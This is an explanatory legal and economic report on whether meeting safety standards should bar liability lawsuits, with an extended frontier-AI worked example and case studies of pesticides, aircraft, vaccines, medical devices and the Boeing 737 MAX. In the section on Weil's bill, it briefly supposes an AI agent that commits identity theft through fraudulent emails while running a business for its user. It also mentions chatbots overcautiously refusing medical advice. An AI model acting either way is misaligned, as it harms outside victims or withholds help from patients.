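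A federal AI regulator could easily be in either position. Suppose it lets developers guard against weapons misuse either by filtering requests or by restricting a model to approved users. If the regulator explains that it wants companies to try different methods so that it can compare the results, a company that picked the weaker method may be able to rely on *Geier* as a defense. If it explains that it couldn't justify the cost of requiring both, *Williamson* suggests that victims can still sue. The rule's wording might be identical in both cases, so regulators should write down their reasons with future lawsuits in mind.

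A clause preserving liability may not be enough to stop a federal safety standard from blocking lawsuits. The car safety statute provided that compliance did not exempt anyone from liability at common law, but the majority in *Geier* held that the statute still allowed implied preemption. A legislature that wants victims to be able to sue in every case should specify that lawsuits survive even when a regulator has deliberately given companies a choice of how to comply.

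### Monsanto and the approved label

A major test of express preemption was the U.S. Supreme Court case *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. He sued its manufacturer, Monsanto, for failing to put a cancer warning on the label, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must approve pesticide labels, had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer, but the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classified it as a probable carcinogen.

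The federal pesticide statute prohibits states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that this provision barred Durnell's claim. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that Monsanto was legally required to use the EPA-approved label and could face penalties if it added a cancer warning without permission. A jury verdict requiring the warning would therefore have imposed a different requirement. The majority relied heavily on an earlier ruling that gave similar force to federal approval of medical devices.

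Justice Jackson, joined in dissent by Justice Gorsuch, relied on another part of the statute, which says that registering a pesticide is no defence to an offence under the statute and is only initial evidence that the label complies. An approved label can therefore still lack a warning that the statute requires. For example, she noted that in 1999 the EPA approved a label for Monsanto's Roundup with no warning that the product could leak onto the user. The agency soon decided that the label broke the law and fined the company. She argued that approval should not protect Monsanto from a state lawsuit enforcing the same duty, since it had not protected the company from the EPA.

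The majority replied that Monsanto was relying on more than registration, because the EPA had specifically decided that the label needed no cancer warning. It also argued that the dissent's reading would punish companies for doing what the government had required. This is the fairest argument for the company, and it is much stronger than an ordinary compliance defence because Honda could have installed an airbag without asking anyone, while Monsanto, in the majority's view, couldn't lawfully change its label by itself. The dissent disputed this, pointing to at least six cases in which the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings without prior approval.

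The result still leaves victims dependent on the EPA. They can ask it to change a label and challenge a refusal in court, but neither step compensates someone who is already ill. Jackson argued that lawsuits also push manufacturers to look for new evidence of harm, but the majority thought the EPA's powers to collect information were sufficient. A federal appeals court had, however, vacated the agency's 2020 decision on glyphosate.

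Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects the ruling to end the main argument in thousands of Roundup cases and to help companies regulated under other federal statutes with similar wording. The ruling is limited, however, because FIFRA's preemption provision covers only labelling and packaging, and states can still ban a pesticide. The Court also distinguished claims about safety, which the EPA examines when it approves a label, from claims about whether a pesticide works, which it doesn't.

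An AI developer would struggle to use this ruling without a similar federal system. Congress would have to pass a preemption clause, and an agency would have to review the particular feature at issue and stop the company from changing it. A law that requires companies to write and follow a safety framework is very different, because the company can always add another safeguard. If Congress created a federal approval system for AI models, the preemption clause might affect victims more than any of the safety requirements. Justice Thomas, who joined the majority, warned separately that large companies often use their influence over agencies to obtain rules that keep smaller competitors out.

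### Safe harbours and government contracts

A legislature can also reward compliance directly. Colorado's presumption is a mild example. Ohio went further in 2018, giving companies a defence to some data-breach lawsuits if they had a written security programme that reasonably followed a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US standards agency. The company has to prove that it followed the programme, so a victim can still examine its conduct. Several proposals would give AI developers similar protection.

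The protection for government contractors came from judges. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

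- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, traces the government contractor defence to the government's own immunity for policy choices, including the design of military equipment. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Covering the Contractors* (2017) also makes an economic argument that contractors liable for the government's design choices would raise their prices, so the government would end up paying. The institute belongs to a business lobby, but the Supreme Court made the same argument. LSU Law's *The Government Contractor Defense* notes that the defence applies only where state law and federal policy conflict significantly.

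The defence would help an AI company that built a system to detailed military specifications, but probably not one that sold the armed forces the same chatbot it sells to everyone else. In *Boyle*, the Court reasoned that a government ordering a standard helicopter by model number would have no significant interest in which way the hatch opened. The third condition could also be a useful model for an AI safe harbour, because a contractor that conceals a danger loses its protection, which gives companies a reason to tell the government about the dangers they know of.

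### The European rule

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly covers software. This includes AI systems, even those that people use over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 directive. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness.

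A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the product's defect was due to compliance with legal requirements. This exemption applies only if the law compelled the company to make the product in a defective way, so it does not cover a company that met a minimum standard and could have done more. For example, a chatbot developer might qualify if a law required the feature that caused an injury, but it would not qualify merely because it passed every required test before releasing an unsafe chatbot.

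Another exemption, known as the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence, protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so it isn't enough that the company didn't know about the defect or that its competitors hadn't looked for it. The relevant period continues as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which may be a long time for a developer that keeps updating its model. Member states that meet the directive's conditions can restrict or remove this exemption for certain kinds of product.

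Safety standards also affect whether a court finds a product defective. Courts must take relevant safety requirements into account, and must presume a defect if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. The company can try to rebut the presumption. A company that complied gets no matching presumption that its product was not defective, so European law has roughly the same asymmetry as American law.

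Many victims of a frontier AI accident would have no claim under the directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses or for harm to property and data used for business. If a computer worm shut down thousands of companies, they would have to rely on other laws.

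### What a careful AI developer could expect

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to build a computer worm, and a victim sues the developer in the United States. Proof that the developer followed its own safety framework and every applicable AI law would probably not end the case, unless Congress has blocked the claim or the state legislature has created a safe harbour.

The evidence would still help the developer, because a jury might well be impressed by a company that tested its model before release, found a danger and added safeguards to a published plan. It would help less if the law had only required the developer to have a plan, since compliance would then be weak evidence that the plan was any good. The victim's lawyer would ask which other precautions were available, how much they cost, and whether one of them would have stopped the worm.

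The framework might also hurt the developer. Courts usually don't hold a company responsible for harm that it couldn't have foreseen, especially when a criminal caused it. But according to van der Merwe and colleagues, misuse is easier to prove foreseeable when AI companies acknowledge the possibility. A company that publishes a threshold for dangerous hacking abilities would have difficulty claiming in court that it hadn't considered hacking.

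Industry standards can also count against a careless developer. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, even if no law requires those practices. If most developers come to use a particular filter, a company that leaves it out will have to explain why. This rule could partly offset the clauses that let developers reduce their safeguards when their competitors do. A company that reduced them alone would be departing from industry practice, and if all companies reduced them together, a court could still apply *The T. J. Hooper* and find the new practice careless.

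In practice, a weak industry standard would help a company that is being sued. Jurors are entitled to decide that every major AI company was careless, but they may be reluctant to, especially after experts from several companies describe the same routine as normal. The companies that write these standards also have a reason to keep them short, because they know a victim's lawyer may one day read the requirements to a jury.

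## Should a standard replace the threat of a lawsuit or add to it?

Most US courts treat a safety standard as an addition to the threat of a lawsuit, and economic theory mostly supports them. Standards and lawsuits fail for different reasons. A regulator may not know which precautions to require. A company may know but take too few, because it couldn't pay for all the harm it might do or doubts that anyone would sue. Using both covers more of these failures than using either alone. There are exceptions, though. When Congress cut the liability of aircraft and vaccine makers, researchers found no sign that accidents or injuries increased.

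### Who knows, who can pay and who might escape

The usual starting point is the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide which method works better:

- whether the government or the company knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether it might never face a lawsuit
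- how much each method costs to run

Liability usually works better where knowledge is concerned, because the people taking a risk tend to know more about it than the government does. Shavell gives the example of a man cutting down a tree in his backyard. No official could know how likely that tree is to hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let the man decide how careful to be and make him pay if he gets it wrong. The government has the advantage when the facts are widely known, such as the danger of driving explosives through a tunnel, or when understanding them takes scientific expertise that ordinary companies lack.

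Knowledge about the risks of frontier AI is split between developers and governments. Developers know their own models best, but a government may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon. A regulator that receives incident reports from every developer could notice a pattern that no single company can see. Developers also misjudge their models, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't make a company careful about a danger it has failed to notice.

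The next two factors favour regulation, at least for the worst harms, which could cost more than a developer owns. The developer might also never be sued, because victims may not learn that a model was involved, and harm spread over millions of people may be too small for any one of them to sue over. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers disclose so little about their testing and safety procedures that it is hard to establish who should be liable even after an obvious harm.

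Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator also has to inspect companies that would never have hurt anyone. That is a good reason not to license people who cut down trees, but it matters much less for frontier AI, where there are only a few developers and the possible losses run to billions of dollars.

### Why the best standard may be a low one

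Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into mathematics. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, and *h* the harm if one happens. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x)h*

Now suppose that the company has assets *y*, and that a victim would sue with probability *q*. The company minimises

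*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

because it pays only if someone sues, and never more than it has. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the company takes too little care. A regulator avoids that problem by ordering a level of care directly. But if it can't tell dangerous companies from safe ones, it has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

When a company faces both a safety standard and the threat of lawsuits, it takes whichever level of care is higher, the one the standard requires or the one the threat alone would lead it to take. Shavell illustrates this with companies whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard makes each company spend $86.12 on care. If companies can also be sued, and each has assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard falls to $70.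 It then affects only the companies whose accidents would do the least harm, because the threat of lawsuits already makes the others spend more. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of suit is 50%, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best standard goes back up to $86.12.

The dollar amounts are only illustrative, but the pattern matters for AI policy. The right standard is lower when the legal system also allows lawsuits than when it doesn't. If a legislature sets a modest minimum for AI developers because it expects courts to demand more where necessary, it would have to raise that minimum before making compliance a complete defence. Safe harbour proposals should therefore specify how demanding the standard will be, and a standard that companies accepted easily as a minimum is unlikely to be demanding enough.

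Shavell also observed that the law already tended to combine minimum standards with lawsuits. He cautioned that this matched his theory only roughly, because interest groups influence the rules too.

### A worked example

Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a developer's models will cause a $100 billion loss, perhaps by helping someone release a computer worm. A monitoring system that costs $400 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. The expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $200 million a year, a saving of $800 million, which is twice what the system costs.

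However, the developer can pay at most $20 billion. The monitoring system would therefore save the developer only 0.8% of $20 billion, or $160 million a year, which is $240 million less than the system costs. The threat of a lawsuit won't persuade the developer to install it, but a government standard that requires it will.

Now suppose that the developer's engineers think of an internal fix that nobody outside the company knows about. It costs $10 million a year, cuts the remaining chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, and is worth $100 million a year to society. If victims can still sue, the fix is worth $20 million a year to the developer, so the developer makes it. If meeting the monitoring standard bars their claims, the fix saves the developer nothing, so the developer has a financial reason not to make it.

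| Legal rule | What the developer does | Yearly cost of precautions | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits, no standard | Takes neither precaution | $0 | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Standard that bars lawsuits | Installs monitoring | $400m | $200m | $600m |
| Standard plus lawsuits | Installs monitoring and makes the fix | $410m | $100m | $510m |

Most of the improvement comes from the standard. Keeping lawsuits as well is worth another $90 million a year.

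This result depends on several assumptions: the developer cares only about money and knows the true probabilities, the regulator enforces the standard perfectly, victims always sue and win, lawsuits cost nothing to run, and the internal fix works only once the monitoring system is in place. A developer that cares about preventing harm, or whose employees do, might well make a $10 million fix whatever the legal rules were.

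The example also assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the victim would have to point to a precaution that the developer should have taken, and outsiders don't know about the one in the example. The victim's lawyers might not find it in the company's internal records, so preserving ordinary negligence claims could achieve less than the table suggests.

### When the answer changes

A richer developer needs less regulation, since it has more to lose in a lawsuit. The monitoring system pays for itself once the developer stands to lose more than $50 billion, because 0.8% of $50 billion is $400 million, the cost of the system. Some frontier developers belong to companies that could pay far more than $20 billion, so liability might be enough for them in this example, though not if the loss were ten times larger.

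Lawsuits can also be too unlikely to influence a developer. If victims have less than an even chance of suing successfully, the developer expects to save less than $10 million from the internal fix and leaves it out, even though the law allows claims. Barring lawsuits would then not reduce safety, but it would take away any compensation victims might have won. This applies to much AI misuse that is hard to trace. It is also a reason to require developers to keep records, because better evidence makes successful lawsuits more likely.

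If the regulator learns about the fix, it can write the fix into the standard, and lawsuits then add nothing. But the developer has no reason to tell the regulator if doing so would only create a new duty.

Finally, lawsuits may cost more than they are worth. In the example, a standard that bars claims becomes the better rule once keeping them costs more than $90 million a year. That total includes legal fees and the lost value of useful products that a developer withholds for fear of a mistaken verdict. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the risk of court errors discourages companies from entering a market or inventing things. If society gains much more from those activities than the company does, society may be better off setting a safety standard and protecting companies that meet it. They conclude that compliance should sometimes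 block lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

A vaccine is a good candidate for complete protection from lawsuits, since it also benefits people who never bought it. Some AI products may have similar benefits, such as a model that finds security flaws in widely used software. The case is harder to make for a general-purpose model whose users already pay the developer well, because the developer has plenty of reason to sell it even if it can be sued.

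### What happens when courts are unpredictable

Shavell's argument for using both methods depends on companies being unable to pay or likely to escape suit. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion even if companies can pay and don't escape suit, as long as they can't predict how much care a court will demand.

Suppose, for example, that courts apply negligence and can judge the internal fix perfectly. Without the fix, the developer faces a 0.2% chance of paying $20 billion, an expected cost of $40 million. With it, the developer isn't negligent and pays nothing. Half of the $40 million saving comes from making the accident less likely, and half comes from no longer being liable for accidents that happen anyway. In their working paper, Kolstad and colleagues call these the injury effect and the liability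 effect.

The threat of liability can lead a developer to take too much care or too little, depending on how unsure it is about what a court will require. If it is only slightly unsure, a little extra spending may remove most of its risk of losing, so it may buy precautions that do almost nothing for safety. If it is very unsure, extra spending hardly changes its odds of winning, so it tends to do too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody could say what a court would think reasonable. Frontier AI is in much the same position now, since there are few relevant verdicts and experts disagree about which precautions work.

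In their model, a minimum standard makes companies more careful because it rules out the lowest levels of care that a court might have accepted. This is an improvement if companies were careless, but a waste if they were already too cautious. The best minimum is again below the ideal level of care, because fear of a lawsuit still leads companies to take more care than the minimum requires. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later filled a gap in the proof by adding a mild assumption.

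An AI standard could help with one danger and do harm with another. A developer may be too careless about biological weapons, because a lawsuit seems unlikely, and too cautious about medical advice, because a chatbot's refusal to answer protects the company but not the patient. A standard for weapons testing would then be useful, but a detailed minimum level of caution for medical advice could make the chatbot worse.

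### Weil's case for liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that liability should be the main policy for AI, not just a supplement to regulation. He says liability doesn't have to wait for agreement about how dangerous AI is, and it makes use of what developers know about possible precautions, such as changing a model's design or testing it before they use it widely inside the company. Weil writes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that companies under prescriptive rules have "little reason to exceed" the requirements. This is the reasoning behind the internal fix in the example.

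Weil wants strict liability because he expects courts to ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car than an SUV. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

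He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases that negligence might miss. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent might steal people's identities by sending fraudulent emails. The user couldn't reasonably have foreseen or noticed this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented it. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if a human who did the same thing would be liable, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the conduct or could have foreseen it.

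This is a persuasive case against letting compliance bar lawsuits, particularly for harm to outsiders. Dissatisfied customers can put pressure on a developer by switching to another chatbot, but people whose identities its agent has stolen can't. The argument is less persuasive as a case for relying mainly on liability when the harm could be catastrophic. In the worked example, the developer is strictly liable and victims always win, but it still refuses to install the monitoring system because it can't lose more than $20 billion.

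Liability also leaves each developer to act on its own estimate of the danger. This avoids the need for political agreement, but an overconfident company will take too little care. Weil accepts that federal legislation could combine liability with safety testing and compulsory insurance, and insurance more directly addresses the problem of a company that can't pay.

### Could insurers do the regulating?

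An insurer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can adjust its price, refuse cover, inspect companies, make them follow a safety code, leave them to bear part of each loss and reject claims from those that broke the terms of the policy. But insurance also makes customers less worried about accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but it did not fund the research.

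Suppose the developer in the example must buy $60 billion of cover on top of the $20 billion it could pay itself. The monitoring system would cut the insurer's expected losses by 0.8% of $60 billion, or $480 million a year. If the insurer passes that saving on through a lower premium, the developer gains $640 million, including the $160 million from its own exposure, so it would spend the $400 million on monitoring. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the developer does, the developer still gains only $160 million and wouldn't buy the system. If the policy also covers the developer's own $20 billion at a fixed price, the developer has no money at stake.

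The idea therefore depends on whether the insurer can tell that the monitoring system works. Critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and advised customers to hide information. Trout takes these failures seriously and doubts that an ordinary insurance market would do much for frontier AI safety. Standard policies typically exclude catastrophic losses, and a law that only required broad cover could produce many cheap policies and little inspection.

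Trout instead proposes a narrow mandate that would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, a single specialised insurer that they own together. The law would bar them from using a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for its rivals' disasters and so would have a reason to check their safety. But the members would also share an interest in keeping the rules cheap to follow, and a government would have to watch for that.

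Even with insurance of this kind, legislators still have to choose whether a standard replaces lawsuits or adds to them. If meeting a government standard blocks victims' claims, the insurer has little to pay for and little reason to inspect anything beyond the standard, so a safe harbour would weaken scrutiny by insurers as well as by courts.

### Small aircraft: fewer lawsuits and fewer accidents

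Small private aircraft provide the best-known evidence that liability does not always add safety. These aircraft last for decades, and until 1994 their makers could be sued over any plane they had ever built. Congress then passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most product liability claims against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was more than 18 years old. Cessna's general counsel estimated in 1997 that the number of new lawsuits had fallen by more than half.

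*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age limit as a natural experiment. When the maker's liability for a plane ended, the plane was at least 18 years old and the maker could do little to change it. If accidents changed at that point, the likely cause was a change in how owners and pilots behaved.

In a 2008 version of the study, Helland and Tabarrok compared older and younger planes before and after the law, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and allowing for age, model and year of manufacture. A plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11% when its maker's liability ended. They got almost the same figure from planes that reached the age limit in the years after 1994. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, which suggests the real law caused it. A simpler comparison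 of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 15%, but that result was not statistically significant. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a summary by Tabarrok, gives the final published estimate as 13.6%.

Pilots who could no longer sue the maker did more to protect themselves. They flew much less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans, and owners retired some of their old planes. Part of the improvement therefore comes from less flying, because the study measures accidents per plane, not per hour in the air. Flying less is a loss to people who enjoy it or need it. Still, many pilots and owners had supported the law, so they presumably thought the trade-off was worthwhile.

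Something similar could happen with AI when the customer controls much of the risk. A business that lets an AI agent pay its bills might check the agent's work more carefully if it couldn't recover its losses from the developer. But a stranger whose bank account the agent empties has no chance to be careful. Congress recognised this difference in the aircraft law by still letting people on the ground sue, according to AVweb's *GARA*. The same article says that a maker also lost its protection if it had knowingly misled the aviation regulator or concealed information from it.

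The study also doesn't measure the effect that matters most for AI developers, which is how manufacturers behave when they no longer fear lawsuits. Helland and Tabarrok chose a situation in which the maker could not change how much care it took. But a frontier developer can alter its model long after release, and it decides every few months how much to spend on making the next one safe.

### Vaccines: lower prices and no visible loss of safety

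Vaccines are a better test of the claim that a strict standard makes lawsuits unnecessary. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks a medicine before anyone can sell it. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010) argue in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that if the FDA demands more safety than the fear of lawsuits would have produced, lawsuits don't make the product any safer. In their view, lawsuits then work like a tax that raises the product's price, so some patients go without it. In the worked example, this would mean that the regulator already requires the monitoring system and there is no internal fix left to find.

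Philipson and colleagues used the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began in 1988, as their test case. Lawsuits over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had multiplied in the early 1980s, mostly because of its whooping cough component. By comparing its price with that of a similar vaccine without the component, the researchers estimated that liability made up almost 96% of the price in 1986. Congress then required injured patients to seek compensation from a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, before they could sue. Between 1988 and 1995, the vaccine's pre-tax price fell 34%, from $11.78 to $7.73 in 2008 dollars, while the price of the comparison vaccine rose slightly. The researchers found no evidence that vaccines became less safe.

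This also counts against the view that liability always adds safety, though less strongly than the aircraft result. Serious vaccine injuries are rare, so a small decline in safety would be hard to detect. The companies also kept some liability, because a patient who rejected the fund's decision could still bring certain claims against them.

Injured patients could still get compensation. From 1989 to 2009 the fund paid about 2,400 claims, averaging around $1 million each. Patients did not have to prove carelessness, and the programme presumed that the vaccine had caused any injury that was on an official list and happened soon enough after vaccination. An AI safe harbour that blocked lawsuits without creating a fund would copy only the part of this arrangement that benefits companies.

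The bigger obstacle to applying this result to AI is that the FDA's checks are stricter than an AI standard's might be. A vaccine maker has to run clinical trials and show the results to an agency that can refuse approval, whereas an AI developer may be able to satisfy a standard by following a plan it wrote itself. It would be hard to argue that such a standard already requires more care than the fear of lawsuits would. The people at risk also differ. Part of Philipson and colleagues' case is that cheaper medicine helps the same patients whom the products can harm, but cheaper AI does little for the victim of someone else's cyberattack.

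A related paper, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective*, estimates that consumers would gain between $47.8 billion and $754.7 billion a year if the US exempted drug companies from liability for activities that the FDA regulates well. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of the cost of a drug comes from liability, and that uncertainty would be at least as large for AI.

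### Medical devices: safer products, but fewer of them

Medical devices provide some evidence of how manufacturers respond to protection from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court blocked many state lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, but makers of other devices could still be sued. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) compares types of device before and after that decision. Approvals rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones, which suggests that companies brought out more of the products they had most feared being sued over. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with some of the legal risk having moved to them from manufacturers.

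More approvals in risky categories don't necessarily mean more injuries, and some of those devices may have saved patients who had no good alternative. But the finding suggests that immunity can change a manufacturer's decisions once a regulator has approved the product.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied how lawsuits affected leading medical device companies. After litigation, both the sued companies and others selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products. Patenting did not slow, and the decline did not spread to other types of device. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2024), they reported that devices introduced after litigation had fewer and less severe adverse events than earlier ones. This is an association, and companies may have dropped their riskiest projects instead of making each device safer. Either way, it is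 evidence that lawsuits can improve safety even in an industry with a powerful regulator.

Of the three industries, devices are probably the closest comparison to AI, because the manufacturer controls the design and keeps releasing new versions. If AI developers responded the same way, lawsuits over a particular use, such as companion chatbots, would lead companies across the industry to release fewer new products of that kind, even if they hadn't been sued. The products they did release would tend to be safer. Developers would probably continue their research, much as device companies kept filing patents, and other uses of AI would be largely unaffected.

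## What did aircraft certification do to Boeing's accountability?

Boeing had to pay after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, even though the government had certified the aircraft. Certification even helped prosecutors, who charged Boeing with deceiving the agency responsible for it. The certification system had failed before the crashes. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work, and the regulator approved the design without understanding the software that later contributed to both crashes.

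### How an airliner gets approved

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and an airworthiness certificate for each new plane. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show that the design meets them, then carries out the tests and analyses. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017.

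Boeing could seek approval for the 737 MAX as a modification of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to re-examine only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. It can also ask to follow older versions of some rules. For example, the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings would be impractical and too expensive on the MAX. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

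Federal law also lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people. At Boeing, employees paid by the company check its designs on the FAA's behalf. After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine the arrangement. According to the team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. Those 45 people, 24 of them engineers, were responsible for five families of Boeing aircraft.

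The FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the project's certification plans, and handed over more as the work went on. Most aviation authorities use delegation because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. The review team concluded that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved, but the FAA did not do so in this case.

### The software and what Boeing said about it

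The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly when there was no need.

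In June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing agreed. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining their pilots in simulators, so it had a commercial reason to make the MAX look as much like the old 737 as possible.

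Boeing also had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this evidence, and found no sign that any had told the agency. In 2015, another representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

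Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. In March 2016, its managers approved a version that could also move the tail further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the request didn't know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

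Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes, and the FAA's review team independently reached similar conclusions about what the agency knew. The team found that Boeing had mentioned MCAS to some FAA staff, but had scattered the details across many documents and not updated some of them after the redesign. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The FAA had first kept the safety documents for MCAS for itself, then transferred them to Boeing's unit.

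FAA staff could not have judged MCAS properly from the documents they had. Boeing was partly responsible for this, but the FAA had chosen to delegate the relevant work and hadn't asked enough questions. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

### Two crashes and a claim of compliance

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the tail control. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this fix in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

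The FAA responded by telling airlines which emergency procedure to follow, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

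Boeing accepted in 2019 that MCAS had contributed to the crashes. But in April of that year its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, also told reporters that the company had followed its usual steps for designing and certifying an aircraft. The House committee found that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification complied with the rules. Its staff said that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

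Some of the rules were poor guides to safety. FAA guidance for test flights assumed that pilots would take about one second to notice a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS could move the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move the tail only 1.08 degrees before the pilot intervened, which Boeing considered manageable. But test pilots know which fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second assumption. Part of the assumption dated from the 1960s, and the review cited research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond.

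Boeing's probability calculation was also generous. It classed one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so the chance of that failure had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing reached this figure partly by assuming that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only one time in a thousand. On that assumption, the system itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 and still meet the target:

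*1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000*

The review team noted that this wasn't the industry's standard way of showing compliance.

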